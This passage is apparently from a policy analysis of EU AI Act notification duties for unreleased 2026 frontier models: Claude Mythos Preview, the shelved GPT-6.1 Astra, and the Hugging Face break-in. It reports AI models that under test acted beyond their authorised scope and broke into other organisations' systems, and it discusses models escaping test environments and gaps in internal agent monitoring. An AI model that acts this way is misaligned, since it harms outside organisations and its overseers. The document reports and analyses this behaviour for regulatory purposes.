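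More reporting would also leave the Commission dependent on what companies write. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check its reports, although they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic when an honest report might lead a regulator to restrict a company's most valuable research tool.

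### Embedded evaluators

One way to check is to have outside evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

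The evaluators embedded at OpenAI did not have full access. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Since then, Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access.

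*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with a detailed public report at least every quarter. If our company had hosted evaluators from March, they would have seen staff start using the model in June, and their next report could have appeared before the September release. Evaluators would mostly work with information that stays on the company's premises, which eases the security problem. They might still come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Hosting them would also take staff time, and the company would have to accept that they might find something embarrassing or unlawful.

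The recommended minimum covers how the company monitors its internal agents, how it restricts them and whether its models are aligned. It does not include measuring how much AI speeds up research, so evaluators would have to agree a wider scope to measure that. The paper also recommends reporting serious or unresolved concerns to a government body only when other safeguards, such as the company's board, have failed to deal with them. Otherwise the Commission would see only the published report.

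On 27 November 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on such evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what evaluators should be able to see, how long they should stay, what they may publish and when a provider may redact their findings. It also asks whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade the evaluators. Applicants must submit proposals, which the Office will combine into a document for discussion.

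The call does not require companies to host anyone, and it concerns models with systemic risk under the Act. But its examples of possible access include "internal-only models", internal deployment logs and advance notice of new training methods. If the AI Office came to expect that much access, a company that hosted evaluators because of a model it sells could also show them a model it had never notified the Commission of.

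## Claude Mythos Preview and other unreleased models of 2026

In 2026, the Commission had to deal with unreleased models. Anthropic supplied its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected companies. In July, OpenAI models under test reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

### Mythos by date

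According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a review of whether the model behaved as intended. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. By comparison, OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for six months.

Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic created Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that most were American companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorganChase. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and Farrell notes that it published test results within six days of the announcement.

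The Commission did not have access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 17 April, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it was discussing Anthropic's models with the company, including the cybersecurity models, which were not yet available in the EU. By 4 May, Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities and risks, according to Reuters' *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says* (2026). A week later, Regnier said that there had been "four or five meetings" but that the Commission still had no access after weeks of trying. By then, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the AI Office.

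Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, and Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* confirms that the visit took place. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including how much access Anthropic might get to European systems while the agency used the model.

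On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the offer to ENISA "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The US had lifted its restrictions by 14 July, when members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee, according to IAPP.

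ENISA had access to Mythos by 10 September, five months after the announcement. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the agency was testing Mythos 5 but would not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In October, the Commission's public statements about Anthropic turned to incidents in which the company's models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

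### Whether Anthropic notified the Commission

There appears to be no public record of whether Anthropic notified the Commission of Mythos Preview under Article 52. Because notices are confidential and the Commission has not published its list of systemic-risk models, the lack of a record is not evidence that Anthropic failed to notify.

The Commission's efforts to learn about the model in April and May do not show whether it had been notified. An ordinary notice contains a compute estimate and an explanation of the method, so an official who had one would still have had to ask what Mythos could do to a bank's software.

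Claude Mythos Preview almost certainly exceeded the threshold. Farrell describes it as Anthropic's largest model, and Epoch AI had already put the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4 at about five times the threshold. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS also sees little doubt that Mythos Preview would be a systemic-risk model. It is unclear whether Anthropic had placed it on the EU market or planned to.

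### Supplying partners and using the model in-house

Anthropic used Mythos only internally until it gave outsiders access. Whether the duty to notify applied before then depends on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market, which is unsettled.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic was supplying the model to other companies and could no longer argue that there was no second party. The Act does not require a public offer, so a company that supplies a model to even ten vetted customers in the EU has placed it on the market there.

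The remaining issue is where Anthropic's partners used Mythos. The Commission described Anthropic's cybersecurity models as unavailable in the EU, but large American companies often have engineers in Europe. Anthropic would struggle to deny that it had supplied the model for use in the EU if it let a partner's engineers in Dublin use it, but would have a good argument that it had not if it blocked access from Europe.

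CMS finds it unclear whether the Act's rule on output used in the EU would cover a model blocked in Europe but used to hack software there. The rule seems to apply more easily to a security patch than to an attack, since a partner could write a patch with Mythos in California and install it on computers in Paris. But the rule does not by itself create a duty to notify the Commission.

CMS also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That seems doubtful for Project Glasswing, because the partners were repairing software that they and their customers relied on, which looks much more like using a product than testing one. However, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) did describe the project as a way for organisations to test Mythos before a wider release.

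A third commentary, Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, treats the limited release as a way of complying with the Code of Practice, since staged access and vetted users are among the safeguards that providers can adopt. That is fair, but on the Commission's reading safeguards do not take a model out of the systemic-risk class, so a provider that limits a model's release must still notify the Commission.

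Regnier based his first public comments, in April, on the Code, saying that signatories such as Anthropic must assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to CNA's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. This is a broad view of what signatories have promised, but it has no direct bearing on Article 52. In May he went further and cited the Act itself, along with EU cybersecurity law, as the means of responding to such risks, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). He did not claim in either statement that Mythos was on the EU market or that Anthropic owed a notice.

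### When the notice would have been due

The two-week notification period can begin before training, so Anthropic's plans matter more than its releases. The start date of the main training run does not appear to be public. If the run took three months, as frontier runs can, and finished just before staff got the model, it began in November 2025. The table uses that assumption and counts the two weeks for each later decision from the date of that decision.

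| What brought the model within the duty | When the notice was due |
|---|---|
| Anthropic planned an EU release from the start | Around November 2025 |
| Anthropic planned internal use that counts as placing on the market | Around November 2025 |
| Anthropic decided later to supply partners for use in the EU | By 21 April 2026 at the latest |
| Anthropic decided only in late May to supply ENISA | About 14 June 2026 |
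| None of these | Never |

A notice in November would have reached the AI Office more than four months before the announcement. It would have revealed that Anthropic was planning a very large model, and how large, but it would not have mentioned hacking, because nobody could yet have tested the model for it.

Supplying a model to an EU agency such as ENISA, even free of charge, could count as placing it on the market, so granting the Commission's own requests for access might have brought Mythos within the duty to notify. Anthropic could argue that lending a model to a public body for testing is not a commercial activity.

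There is little public evidence of Anthropic's plans. Mediafax reports that in late May the company said it expected to offer "Mythos-class" models to all its customers within weeks. Anthropic therefore intended a wide release at that point, but the statement does not establish when it formed that intention or whether the term referred to Mythos Preview or a successor.

Mythos 5 is a much easier case because it belonged to a model on the EU market, even though few customers could use Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic (2026) describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model, and Fable 5 was available to European users until the June shutdown. The Commission treats versions from the same pre-training run as one model, so one notice would have covered both. That notice would also have covered Mythos Preview if it came from the same pre-training run, but we can't tell whether it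 did from the description of the later model as "new".

### What the Commission could have done

The Commission could have tried to designate Mythos Preview as a systemic-risk model. It had not done so by 12 May, according to Schaefer, and no designation appears to have become public since. CMS considered designation unlikely to be productive. That seems right, because it would not have given the Commission access to the model, and Anthropic could have challenged the decision by arguing that it had never placed the model on the EU market.

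Until 2 August 2026, the Commission also had no power to compel an answer, but it could still have asked Anthropic some simple questions:

- Did any partner use Mythos in the EU?
- Did Anthropic plan to release it there, and since when?
- What had staff used it for since 24 February, and where?

The answers would have largely settled whether a notice was due. The AI Office also had reason under the Code to ask about internal use, because signatories promise not to use a model until they have decided that its risks are acceptable. Press accounts of the meetings mention cyber capabilities and access but not these questions, though the accounts are too brief to rule out that officials asked them.

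Anthropic agreed in negotiations to give access to ENISA, which is a separate agency from the AI Office. The Next Web presents this access as one of the first examples of the Act's system at work, but the Commission has not said whether its new powers influenced the company. Britain obtained access earlier without any comparable law, so the episode is better evidence for the value of technical expertise and good relations than for that of Article 52.

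### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

Assuming the release would have included the EU, whether OpenAI had to notify the Commission about GPT-6.1 depends on how it made the model. The name suggests an update to GPT-6 Astra. If both came from the same pre-training run, the Commission treats them as one model, and the notice for GPT-6 Astra would cover both. If GPT-6.1 had its own pre-training run above the threshold, OpenAI had to submit a separate notice before that run began, probably months before September, and shelving the model later would not cancel that duty.

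The notice would not have mentioned the test results in either case. The Code would not necessarily have required OpenAI to report them either, because a signatory has to provide a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. If GPT-6.1 was a separate model, OpenAI could decide it was too unreliable to sell and would not have to send the AI Office a report explaining why.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the AI Office might have learned more from the Model Report for that model. A Model Report must outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, and at the time OpenAI was planning to release the update within weeks. If the failed tests also cast doubt on the safety case for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would have to update the report. What the AI Office received does not appear to be public.

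Virkkunen said in October that a company should not put a system on the market if the company itself calls it very dangerous, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI took roughly this approach with GPT-6.1. But staff can still use a model that is kept off the market, and it could do damage inside the company too if it takes actions it wasn't authorized to take.

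### The Hugging Face incident

Accounts differ on whether the models that reached Hugging Face's systems had been released. MLex (2026) calls them unreleased, while The Next Web reports that one was OpenAI's flagship, Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role.

If Sol exceeded the threshold and OpenAI intended to sell it in the EU, OpenAI had to notify the Commission long before July. The duty is less clear for the research model. If it came from the same pre-training run as Sol or another released model, it needed no separate notice, and the Commission might never have learned from the existing notice that a research version existed. If it had its own run, OpenAI had to notify the Commission only if it planned to release the model or if its internal use counted as placing the model on the market.

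The Commission's statements have not made this much clearer. In September it told MLex that internal use, including the testing done by OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". His objection is especially strong for notification, because a company has to know before training whether it must notify.

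In October an unnamed Commission official took a narrower position in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the passage. The Act would become enforceable, however, if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers.

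Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an escaped agent into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the research exemption should not create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent is operating in the real world.

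Uuk has the better argument about what the law should cover, but Scannell has the better one about notification. A company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone, even though the comparison with a virus explains why a regulator would want to act.

Even if it did, the notice would come too late to be useful. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company discovered its own role on 20 July. A two-week deadline would fall on 27 July if counted from the end of the attack, or 3 August if counted from the discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents by 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, so a compute estimate would have added little.

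Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office later found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other topics, whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The AI Office needed this information before July, but Article 52 does not require companies to provide it.

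### How these cases became public

These cases became public because Anthropic announced Mythos itself, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and the Hugging Face attack had a victim outside the company. They cannot show how often companies comply with Article 52, because a notice sent on time would have stayed confidential. They also provide little evidence about models that developers never announce and that cause no visible trouble. They do show that even a timely notice would have left out what the Commission most wanted to know, because the companies discovered it only by testing or using the models.
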